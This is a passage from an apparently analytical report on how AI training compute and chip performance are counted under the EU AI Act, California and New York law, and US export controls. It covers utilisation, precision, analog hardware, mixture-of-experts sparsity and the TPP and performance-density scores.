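The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. For a large dense transformer with *P* parameters (weights) and *D* training tokens, this comes to

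$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

which is the estimate of six operations per weight per token from the first section.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 150 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 6 × 1.5 × 10¹¹ × 1.2 × 10¹³ = 1.08 × 10²⁵. Suppose also that the run uses 8,000 H100s for 40 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. Forty days is 3.456 million seconds, so the hardware formula gives 8,000 × 3.456 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 1.09 × 10²⁵. The Commission asks for two significant figures, so both methods give 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

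The agreement depends on the utilization figure. If the chips had averaged 35 percent utilization, the hardware formula would give 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the model would be under the threshold. The permitted error margin is wider than that difference, so a developer can honestly report anything from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ for a model whose true total is on the other side of the threshold.

Utilisation is also hard to establish independently. Engineers usually calculate it by dividing the architecture-based count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak in the same time, so putting that percentage into the hardware formula returns the architecture-based count. A common alternative is the "GPU utilisation" shown by standard monitoring software, which measures the share of time in which the chip was doing any work at all. That figure could easily be 95 percent during the run above,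 and the formula would then give 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The guidelines estimate training compute for eight example models, using only one method for each. For the last, a language model with a billion parameters, officials multiplied 370,000 hours of H100 time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent to get 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which Meta reported the same number of hours and up to 9 trillion training tokens. That model has 1.23 billion weights, so the architecture formula gives 6.6 × 10²², about a tenth as much. Only the hardware estimate exceeds 10²³, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. Meta built the model partly from larger ones, so neither estimate fully accounts for its training, but an actual utilisation of 5 percent would explain the whole difference.

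The architecture formula undercounts operations because it leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. The undercount grows with the length of the text. As a fraction of the rest of the computation, attention adds roughly the context length divided by the product of 12 and the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). If the 150-billion-weight model has 80 layers and a width of 12,500, attention adds about 5 percent for texts of 8,000 tokens and 85 percent for texts of 128,000. Developers usually save long texts for the end of training, so the overall error is normally much smaller than 85 percent.

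The Commission seems to have misstated the condition for ignoring this computation. A footnote in the guidelines allows it when the number of *parameters* is well above a twelfth of the context length, which is true of practically every language model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula, states the condition for the model's *width*.

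### Which computation belongs in the total

Both formulas require deciding where training begins and ends. For the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines' general rule is that developers should count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, even examples they later discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

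The exceptions are substantial. Developers do not have to count computation used for publicly accessible synthetic data, safety tests, failed experiments, or training auxiliary models such as reward models, which score answers during training. They also do not have to count the training of a "parent" model whose abilities they distil into a smaller one.

Suppose a parent model with a trillion weights generates a trillion tokens of unpublished training text. Its forward passes take 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a student model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, including these, takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The student's total is 3.2 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold, even if training the parent took 10²⁶. So a lot of computation on ordinary GPUs can contribute to a model's abilities without being counted toward its total.

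California's total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Synthetic data isn't on that list. A developer could therefore correctly calculate different totals for the same model under EU and California rules.

### Low-precision training

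The guidelines explicitly count operations equally at every floating-point precision, so a 4-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. The US export score instead weights operations by bit length.

At 8 bits, an H100's peak rate doubles to about 1,979 trillion operations per second. If utilisation stays at 40 percent, the 8,000 chips train the 150-billion-weight model in 20 days instead of 40, and the hardware formula again gives 1.09 × 10²⁵. If a chip doubled its rate again at 4 bits, the run would take 10 days and the total would still be the same. The architecture formula does not include precision.

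Numbers only a few bits long can still be floating-point. Nvidia's 4-bit format represents 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Each is a small integer scaled by a power of two, which fits the EU definition, so 4-bit training passes the first test.

Equal counting also seems to pass the tracking test. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the matrix multiplications in 4-bit numbers. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 percent for a version trained at 8 bits. If regulators had weighted operations by bit length, the 4-bit multiplications would have counted half as much as 8-bit ones, even though they produced nearly the same model. The researchers had to keep some sensitive layers at higher precision, and the run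 used only about 7 × 10²³ operations, so the result might not hold at the frontier.

Measurement gets harder, though, because an inspector who calculates the maximum number of operations from the number of chips and days also needs to know the precision. A cluster that completes 4 × 10²⁴ operations in a month at 16 bits might complete 1.6 × 10²⁵ at 4 bits, and only the second total is over the EU threshold.

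### Integer, ternary and analog arithmetic

The harder cases involve arithmetic that isn't floating-point, or isn't digital. With 8-bit integers, a chip might store 0.75 as the integer 96, with a scale factor of 1/128 that applies to the whole matrix. The arithmetic circuits process only the 96. A developer could argue that this is integer arithmetic and falls outside the EU definition. A regulator could answer that 96 × 2⁻⁷ is an integer scaled by a power of two, which is how Article 3 describes a floating-point number. The developer could reply that the exponent doesn't float, since the whole matrix shares it. This argument wouldn't matter in California, where integer operations count anyway.

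Ternary models go further by limiting weights to −1, 0 or 1, so their weighted sums need no multiplication. For example, with inputs of 12, 5 and 9 and weights of 1, 0 and −1, the weighted sum is 12 − 9 = 3. Microsoft researchers trained a ternary model with 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens (Ma and colleagues, 2025, *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*). By the architecture formula, the training took 4.8 × 10²² operations.

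The EU definition still covers ternary training today because GPUs do the training in floating-point arithmetic. A correction of 0.001 has no effect on a weight that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Training software therefore keeps a more precise copy of every weight, applies the corrections to the copy, and rounds it to one of the three values for each forward pass. Only the finished model can run on additions and subtractions of small integers.

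Future hardware could change that by doing the forward pass, which takes two of the six operations, in integers during training as well. If the 150-billion-weight model were ternary and a regulator left those two out, its total would fall from 1.08 × 10²⁵ to 7.2 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would no longer apply. Under the American wording the additions would count, though someone would have to decide whether an addition that replaces a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. (Skipping the zeros raises a further problem, which belongs to sparse counting.)

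Analog arithmetic falls outside both wordings. When currents add on a wire in an in-memory chip, the circuit handles no integers or floating-point numbers until a converter reads the result. The hardware formula can't be applied because the chip has no *H*, the peak rate in floating-point operations per second. A manufacturer can quote an equivalent rate, as Wang and colleagues did for their optical device, but that rate describes how much work a digital chip would need to do to keep up.

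The architecture formula can still give a figure for analog training. If a developer trained the 150-billion-weight model on analog chips with ordinary forward and backward passes, the number of weights and the training tokens would be the same, so 6*PD* would still be 1.08 × 10²⁵. This figure is a reasonable conversion into digital terms, and the guidelines allow for it because developers may choose their method.

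The conversion becomes less reliable as the training method moves away from backpropagation, because the factor of 6 assumes backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation has no backward pass, and the circuit instead settles twice for each training example. A digital computer could imitate each settling with a series of small steps, each needing about two operations per weight. Ten steps per settling would make 40 operations per weight per example, and 50 steps would make 200. The physics doesn't determine the right number of steps, so a developer and a regulator could defensibly reach counts that differ by a factor of five.

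Recital 111 of the Act refers to computation that enhances a model "prior to deployment", while the guidelines expect developers to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle. It isn't clear which applies to a spiking chip that keeps updating its weights in use.

The architecture formula uses the number of weights and tokens a developer reports. For a GPU run, an official can compare these figures with the number of chips and days, perhaps using electricity or rental records. For an analog run with no agreed peak rate, the official can't make this comparison and must rely on the developer's figures, even where the formula works.

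### Purposive reading and designation

A court could close part of this gap by interpreting the Act according to its purpose. Article 51(2) refers to the "amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations". The court could read this to mean that any computation counts and that floating-point operations are only the unit, much as engineers rate electric motors in horsepower. Integer and ternary training would then clearly count, as would analog training wherever a sensible conversion exists.

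The objection is that legislators defined the unit, and a company facing a fine is entitled to rely on their definition. I think this objection is weak for integers, because they are so close to floating-point numbers that excluding them would make the threshold arbitrary. It is stronger for analog machines, especially where the conversion depends on an arbitrary number of steps.

The Act's systemic-risk rules cover any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, however many operations its training took. Passing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A European Commission question-and-answer page explains that the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. Annex XIII of the Act, which lists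 the criteria, allows officials to infer the amount of computation from the cost, duration or energy use of training, and training on an analog machine has all three.

The Commission could struggle to find out about a model trained on analog hardware. According to the guidelines, developers currently have to notify it only when a model meets the compute threshold, or when they modify a high-impact model heavily enough to meet a related one. A developer who concludes in good faith that an analog run involved no floating-point operations therefore has nothing to report. The Commission would have to notice the model on its own or wait for an alert from its scientific panel. LexisNexis lists the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised" for 2026.

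American state law has no equivalent fallback. A model at or below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but legislators must pass a new law to adopt them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) therefore overstates the flexibility when it describes the definitions as "to be updated annually".

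### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some researchers think compute thresholds are a mistake even for GPUs. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024), a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to be useful. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones, and techniques applied after training add abilities that the threshold doesn't account for. Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so any particular number is hard to justify.

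One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than 20 times as many weights. The difference in size somewhat overstates the problem for compute thresholds, which count operations rather than weights. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so the architecture formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Even so, a fivefold reduction in compute in a year is enough to make a fixed threshold outdated quickly.

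Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend thresholds as an initial filter to identify models that warrant notification and testing. They argue that compute should serve only this purpose, and that the test results rather than the operation count should determine what precautions a developer takes. They consider compute a better filter than the alternatives because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

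The EU procedure largely follows this approach. Developers must estimate their total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. They can then cite benchmark results to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but their duties continue while the Commission decides. The guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy".

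A compute threshold used as a first filter handles false alarms well, because a harmless model that crosses it can be tested and released from the extra duties. It does much less about the models it misses, and Hooker's criticism is mainly about those. Replying that compute is only a first filter doesn't answer this criticism unless officials have another way to find the missed models. The EU has a way to do this, though it is slow, but California and New York do not.

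Unusual hardware makes this worse by removing some of the advantages Heim and Koessler rely on. Developers could still estimate an analog run's compute in advance from the number of weights and tokens. But outsiders would struggle to verify the estimate, and nobody knows whether the converted number would correlate with capability as it does on GPUs, since no one has trained a large language model on analog hardware.

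What the EU threshold should track is also somewhat unclear. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces Article 51(3), under which the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency". These two reasons can call for opposite adjustments. More efficient hardware makes 10²⁵ operations less expensive, so the threshold would need to rise to single out the most advanced models. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so the threshold would need to fall to keep catching models with that capability. The guidelines favour singling out the most advanced models, since they treat "high-impact capabilities" as a level that moves with the frontier. That aim is harder to justify if the concern is what a model can do to the public, because a model is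 no safer after a rival overtakes it.

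## Dense and sparse counting

Multiplying a number by zero and adding the result to a running total leaves the total unchanged, so a computer can skip these operations if the positions of the zeros are known. Engineers call this sparse computation, but they use "sparse" for three different things. Recent GPUs have a feature that skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, or attend to only a fraction of the earlier text. Event-driven hardware, such as a spiking chip, does almost no work until a signal arrives.

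In each case, a regulator has to decide whether a skipped operation counts. The decision changes a GPU's rated speed by a factor of two and the operation count for training one well-known model by a factor of 18, yet few rules address the question.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Wording on sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | In force | Dense rate, for chips that process both dense and sparse matrices |
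| US data-centre control | In force, as an interim rule | Adds up the chip scores, so presumably the same |
| BIS proposal of 2024, computing clusters | Proposed, dormant | Peak rate "without sparsity" |
| BIS proposal of 2024, training runs | Proposed, dormant | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | None in the Act; the guidelines limit one formula to "some dense" models |
| California and New York laws | In force; from January 2027 | None |

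### Two zeros in every four

The GPU feature works on groups of four weights. If two of the four are zero, the chip stores only the other two, with a short label for each one's position, and uses the labels to select the matching inputs. For example, if the weights are 0, 3, 0 and 5 and the inputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the full calculation, 0 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 6 + 5 × 8, gives 52 and takes four multiply-accumulates. The sparse calculation, 3 × 4 + 5 × 8, gives the same result with two.

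The chip finishes in half the time, which manufacturers advertise as a doubled rate. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity and 989 trillion without. The circuits perform 989 trillion either way, and the rest of the advertised figure consists of multiplications by zero that never happen. (The H100's dense rate at 8 bits is also 1,979 trillion, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell which it is.)

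Under the technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), exporters must use the highest rate the manufacturer claims, but if a chip processes both sparse and dense matrices, its export score, TPP, is explicitly the value for dense ones. The H100 therefore scores 15,824. Without the dense-matrix clause, its sparse rate would count and it would score about 31,700.

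Later rules build on the same definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) refers to it in January's change to licensing policy for China. The November limit on remote access equals about 760 H100s, but it would equal about 380 if sparse rates counted.

The 2024 BIS proposal in the Federal Register would have made companies report any computing cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity". That takes about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit rate, or half as many at the sparse rate. The executive order behind the proposal didn't say whether to count sparsity, so companies could have used either rate. BIS settled that question but didn't specify a bit length, and using the dense 8-bit rate would also halve the number of chips.

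BIS did not repeat the phrase in its test for training runs. The omission does little harm, since a developer would not naturally be said to have "used" an operation that the chip skipped. It matters only when someone calculates a total from a peak rate, as in the EU's hardware-based method. A developer who uses the sparse peak still gets the right total if they measure utilisation against that peak, because the utilisation figure halves. If they assume a utilisation figure instead, the error remains. The European Commission's estimate for its billion-parameter example, which assumed 50 percent utilisation, would have doubled to 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations if officials had used the sparse peak.

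### Models that use part of their weights

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same large block of weights, called the feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Such a model's size can be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters, which are the ones any single token uses.

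DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the layer sizes that explain the difference. Each mixture-of-experts layer holds 257 experts of 44 million weights each, or 11.3 billion in total. A token uses nine of them, one shared by all tokens and eight picked by the router, for a total of 396 million weights. The feed-forward network in each of the model's first three layers, which are dense, is exactly the same size. A sparse layer therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense one but stores nearly 29 times as many feed-forward weights.

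DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, a figure that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) also gives. The formula of six operations per parameter per token then has two possible results:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

$$6 \times (671 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.0 \times 10^{25}$$

The model's training compute is a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only active parameters are counted, and six times the threshold if all parameters are counted.

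Counting only active parameters matches the arithmetic performed, because an expert that the router does not select for a token does no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass.

Of the two counts, only the smaller fits the GPU time DeepSeek reports, which is 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million hours for all 14.8 trillion. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak. Running at that peak throughout, they could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, but even that allows only 1.9 × 10²⁵, which makes the larger count physically impossible. The smaller count implies an average of 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for a large run.

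This check is possible only because DeepSeek published the number of tokens as well as the GPU hours. If an official had only the full 2.788 million GPU hours and assumed the 8-bit peak speed and 50 percent utilisation, they would estimate 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is three times the actual number and just under the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines give the right count, but indirectly. They offer the six-operation formula only for "some dense" language models and define *P* in that formula as the total number of parameters. For all other models, developers multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which for DeepSeek-V3 means counting only the active experts. A reader who overlooks the word "dense" and uses DeepSeek-V3's published total in the formula gets an answer 18 times too high.

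The European Commission's (2025) April consultation draft was clearer, defining *P* as the parameters "active per forward pass", which covers dense and sparse models alike. In another passage, officials described mixture of experts as a way of combining smaller models and asked developers to add up the training compute of each. That passage was more confused, because developers normally train all the experts together from the start. In the July version, officials dropped the reference to mixture of experts but kept a general rule about reusing existing weights. That rule still covers "upcycling", in which a developer converts a finished dense model into a mixture of experts, so the dense model's training compute counts toward the total.

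The choice of count matters more with newer models. The larger version of DeepSeek's next generation has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a ratio of 33, compared with 18 for the previous generation. It would reach the EU threshold after 34 trillion training tokens if only active parameters are counted, but after one trillion if all parameters are.

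DeepSeek-V4 also uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier text. In the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the sparse layers merge every four tokens into one entry. A component called the indexer scores these entries, and each new token is compared with only the 512 highest-scoring ones and the latest 128 tokens, which are left unmerged. A text of a million tokens has 250,000 entries, so a token near the end is compared with about 0.2 percent of them.

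The six-operation formula doesn't reflect this saving because it leaves out attention, but a full count does. For the dense model with 150 billion weights in the previous section, attention on texts of 128,000 tokens added 85 percent to the formula's result. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash's settings, attention would add roughly 8 percent, nearly all of it from the indexer, which still has to score every entry. This would reduce the full count by about 40 percent.

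### How much sparse models gain per operation

The active count measures the work correctly, but legislators chose training operations as a sign of capability, and sparse models get more capability out of each operation. The best evidence on how much more is *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. For each sparse design, they estimated the compute a dense model would need to predict text equally well and divided it by the compute the sparse model used.

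This ratio rose steadily as the share of experts used for each token fell, and it also rose with training compute. Expert size affected it too, with the best results when each expert's inner layer was between a quarter and a sixth as wide as the model.

From these results, Tian and colleagues predicted that a model using about 3 percent of its experts per token would need less than a seventh of the compute of a dense one. They then built such a model, with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and trained it on a trillion tokens. A dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, trained on the same tokens, had a slightly higher final loss (prediction error) and did slightly worse on benchmarks. This is a single pair of models from one company, but the result is more convincing than a comparison picked afterwards because the prediction came before the test.

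The six-operation formula gives 5.1 × 10²¹ operations for the sparse model, counting only its active parameters, and 3.7 × 10²² for a dense model of the same ability. Counting all the sparse model's parameters would give 1.05 × 10²³. The sparse model therefore looks seven times smaller than the dense one by the active count and nearly three times larger by the total count. Tian and colleagues point out that neither count can stand in for capability.

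DeepSeek-V3 uses a similar share of its experts, 9 out of 257. If the sevenfold gain held for it, a dense model of equal ability would need about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations and would be over the EU threshold. This figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates the result to a training run some 600 times larger. It is consistent with DeepSeek's own tests, in which V3's base model beat that of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, on most benchmarks. Better data and other design changes presumably account for part of V3's advantage.

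The gain can also be very small. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares tiny models that use equal computation per token. Using experts improved perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by 0.5 percent with 12 active neurons in each feed-forward layer and by 1.1 percent with 48. No developer would use layers that narrow. The experiment was designed to isolate the effect of choosing experts. The result is consistent with the finding that sparse models gain more at larger scale.

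Whether the gain keeps growing matters to regulators. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reviews several studies in which sparse models matched or beat dense ones at the same or lower active compute. Its theoretical analysis, however, identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. The gain would then be a fixed factor that officials could correct for once, for example by multiplying the active count by seven. If Tian and colleagues are right that the gain rises with compute, any fixed multiplier would become too small as training runs grew.

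### Counting events

A mixture-of-experts model does the same amount of feed-forward work for every token, because the router always picks the same number of experts. A spiking chip does one addition for each pulse that arrives, so the amount of work depends on the data.

A spiking network with a billion connections might take 15 time steps to process a token, with pulses on 5 percent of its connections in each step. The chip would perform 10⁹ × 0.05 × 15 = 750 million additions. An ordinary dense network of the same size would perform a billion multiply-accumulates, or two billion operations. A GPU that simulated the spiking network by updating every connection at every step would perform 15 billion multiply-accumulates, or 30 billion operations. Someone could defend any of these as the operation count for that token, and the largest is 40 times the smallest.

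Counting the additions comes closest to measuring the work the chip does. To count them, a developer needs either a record of the chip's pulses or a reliable average for how many connections are active. Before training, when the Commission expects the first estimate, a developer has neither, although a short trial run could supply an average. That average can still drift as the network learns. If activity settled at 3 percent instead of 5, the true total would be 40 percent below the estimate, which is more than the 30 percent error the Commission allows.

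### Dense ratings and sparse chips

Rating chips on dense matrices makes good practical sense because programs seldom reach the advertised sparse rate. A trained network rarely has two zeros in every group of four weights, so developers have to remove weights and then usually retrain the network to recover its accuracy. The sparsity feature also speeds up only the matrix multiplications that fit this pattern. If those take 60 percent of the running time, doubling their speed makes the whole program 1.43 times as fast.

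Zeros in irregular positions are harder to exploit. *Entropy Maximization in Sparse Matrix by Vector Multiplication* (2023) gives three reasons: speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the chip has to fetch numbers from scattered places, and some processing units get more work than others. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) examines irregular sparsity in language models. It finds that many values inside the experts of six existing models can be skipped with almost no loss of accuracy, but skipping them made the models at most 1.37 times as fast overall.

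A sparse rate is also hard to compare between chips, because it depends on how many zeros the manufacturer assumes. The same chip might run at twice its dense rate on matrices that are half zeros and at 20 times its dense rate on matrices that are 95 percent zeros. To use sparse rates, BIS would have to choose a standard matrix, which it doesn't need for dense rates.

Dense ratings suit even mixture-of-experts models. Each expert is an ordinary dense matrix, so a GPU processes the chosen experts with its normal dense arithmetic and skips the others. The chip needs no special feature to benefit from the model's sparsity.

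A dense rating understates how fast a chip designed to skip scattered zeros can process sparse matrices. For example, a chip might perform 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second on any matrix and spend none of them on zeros. On a matrix that is 95 percent zeros, it matches a dense chip performing 2,000 trillion operations per second. Its dense TPP is 800, half the lowest score at which the US chip controls apply. Its sparse TPP would be 16,000, slightly above the H100's.

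Which score is more informative depends on whether developers can build capable models with that many scattered zeros. So far the evidence favours the dense score. Extropic extrapolates that its sparse Z1T model needs about ten times as many training operations as a comparable dense model, whereas mixture-of-experts models need fewer. However, Extropic's model is small and its method is new.

Some chips can process only sparse matrices, but the dense clause in the American wording covers only chips that process both sparse and dense ones. A sparse-only chip would seem to fall under the general instruction to use the highest rate the manufacturer claims, which could be the sparse rate. If the imaginary chip had no dense mode, its score could rise from 800 to 16,000 with no change in what it does on sparse matrices. Under the cluster proposal, a machine with no dense mode would have no rate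 "without sparsity" to report.

BIS could solve both problems by counting only the multiply-accumulates that the circuits can physically perform each second. The H100 would keep its current score, since its circuits perform 989 trillion operations per second in either mode, and the imaginary chip would score 800 with or without a dense mode. But if researchers find a way to build strong models from scattered zeros, that score would greatly understate what the chip can do.

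## Total processing performance and performance density

Total processing performance (TPP), the US export score for chips, largely determines whether an exporter needs a licence to ship a chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now also uses it to limit remote access. The TPP formula works for almost any digital chip that performs multiply-accumulate operations. Performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, depends much more on how manufacturers build GPUs.

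### How exporters calculate the score

The formula is in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the US control list, as the Bureau of Industry and Security published them in January 2025:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, as data sheets already do, so an exporter can normally just multiply the advertised rate by the bit length. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The precision of the running total, which is often higher, does not affect the score.

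If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPP values. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced an earlier score, "bits x TOPS", with total processing performance (TPP) after companies commented that the earlier score could be calculated in several ways. A chip that performs 300 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second would score 2,400 if each counted as one operation and 4,800 if each counted as two. The new notes count each as two, so the chip scores 4,800, exactly the main threshold.

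Nvidia's published dense rates for the H100 give these scores:

| Number format | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit floating point | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit floating point or integer | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The small difference between the last two scores comes from rounding. When the H100 switches from 16 bits to 8, its speed doubles and the bit length halves, so their product stays the same. Without the weighting, the chip's score would double if it were calculated from the 8-bit rate instead of the 16-bit rate.

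A chip's total processing performance changes when its designer favours one number format. Nvidia's B300, a more recent GPU, has a dense rate of about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 at 4 bits. Multiplying each rate by its bit length gives scores of 40,000 and 60,000, and the rule uses the higher one.

Weighting by bit length treats a 4-bit operation as worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. The 4-bit training run in the section on thresholds suggests that it can be worth nearly as much, at least for most of the work in training a language model. A B300 at 4 bits performs 15 times as many operations per second as an H100 at 16 bits, but its TPP is only 3.8 times as high. The EU counts operations equally at every precision, so its measure and TPP can rank the same hardware very differently.

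Ternary chips present the opposite problem. Suppose a chip multiplies 8-bit inputs by weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Its circuits only need to add, subtract or skip, but under the longer-number rule its bit length is 8, the same as for a chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers. The rule doesn't cause this problem on a GPU, where both numbers usually have the same length. Whether the ternary chip's score overstates its capability depends on how good ternary models become.

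The instruction to add up all the processing units can be read in more than one way. Besides its matrix units, the H100 has general-purpose arithmetic units that perform about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Counting them would add 2,144 TPP and bring the total to nearly 18,000. BIS evidently leaves them out, since it set one of its 2025 quotas at 26,900,000 TPP, which is almost exactly 1,700 times the matrix units' 15,824.

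### Which scores require a licence

Entry 3A090 covers chips in two groups, and a chip can enter either group in two ways.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The main threshold is slightly below the score of the A100, the GPU that preceded the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992.

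The entry excludes chips that score below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. This exempts most consumer products, but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games that performs about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores about 5,300. In 2023 BIS created a licence exception for chips like this, which requires advance notice for shipments to China. The test of purpose works equally well for any kind of hardware, but it depends on what the maker says about the product as well as on what it can do.

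The list of countries to which exports require a licence has changed more often than the scores. The Diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence worldwide for the first group, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected the entry's licence table a month later. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule returned to the earlier country groups, which BIS defines by arms embargoes and by concerns about national security and missile proliferation. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for shipments to certain US-headquartered customers.

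Relying on the manufacturer's highest claimed rate works well for a GPU on general sale, because the manufacturer wants buyers to know how fast the GPU is and competitors will test it.

The arrangement is weaker when a foundry makes a chip to another company's design, because TPP can then be hard to verify even for an ordinary digital chip. In its January 2025 rule, BIS observed that designers might misstate a chip's performance and that contracts could stop the foundry from analysing the design file. Even with the file, the foundry could find the performance hard to assess. BIS therefore accepts a data sheet or similar statement of TPP and performance density only from designers it has approved or that meet its criteria. For other designers, it relies on features the foundry can check, such as transistor count.

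### Performance density

Until October 2023, the chip controls combined a performance limit with a limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth. BIS then dropped the bandwidth limit and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area the rule counts. BIS said it added this measure to prevent buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that together were equally powerful.

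An H100's die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 15,824 / 814 = 19.4. If Nvidia divided the design into four smaller chips, each would score 3,956, below the main threshold of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would fall into the stricter group.

Newer manufacturing processes let designers fit more arithmetic into the same space, which raises density. A chip scoring just under 4,800 avoids the stricter group only if its counted area is more than 4,800 / 5.92 = 811 square millimetres. That is close to the largest area a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. The A100, at 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.0. BIS seems to have set both limits with that chip in mind.

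The formula uses the "applicable die area", which includes all the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors. It excludes a GPU's stacked memory, which isn't a logic die, and any die made on an older process with planar transistors. BIS probably excluded these older dies because a designer could otherwise add a large, cheap one to a package and lower the performance density without making the chip any less powerful.

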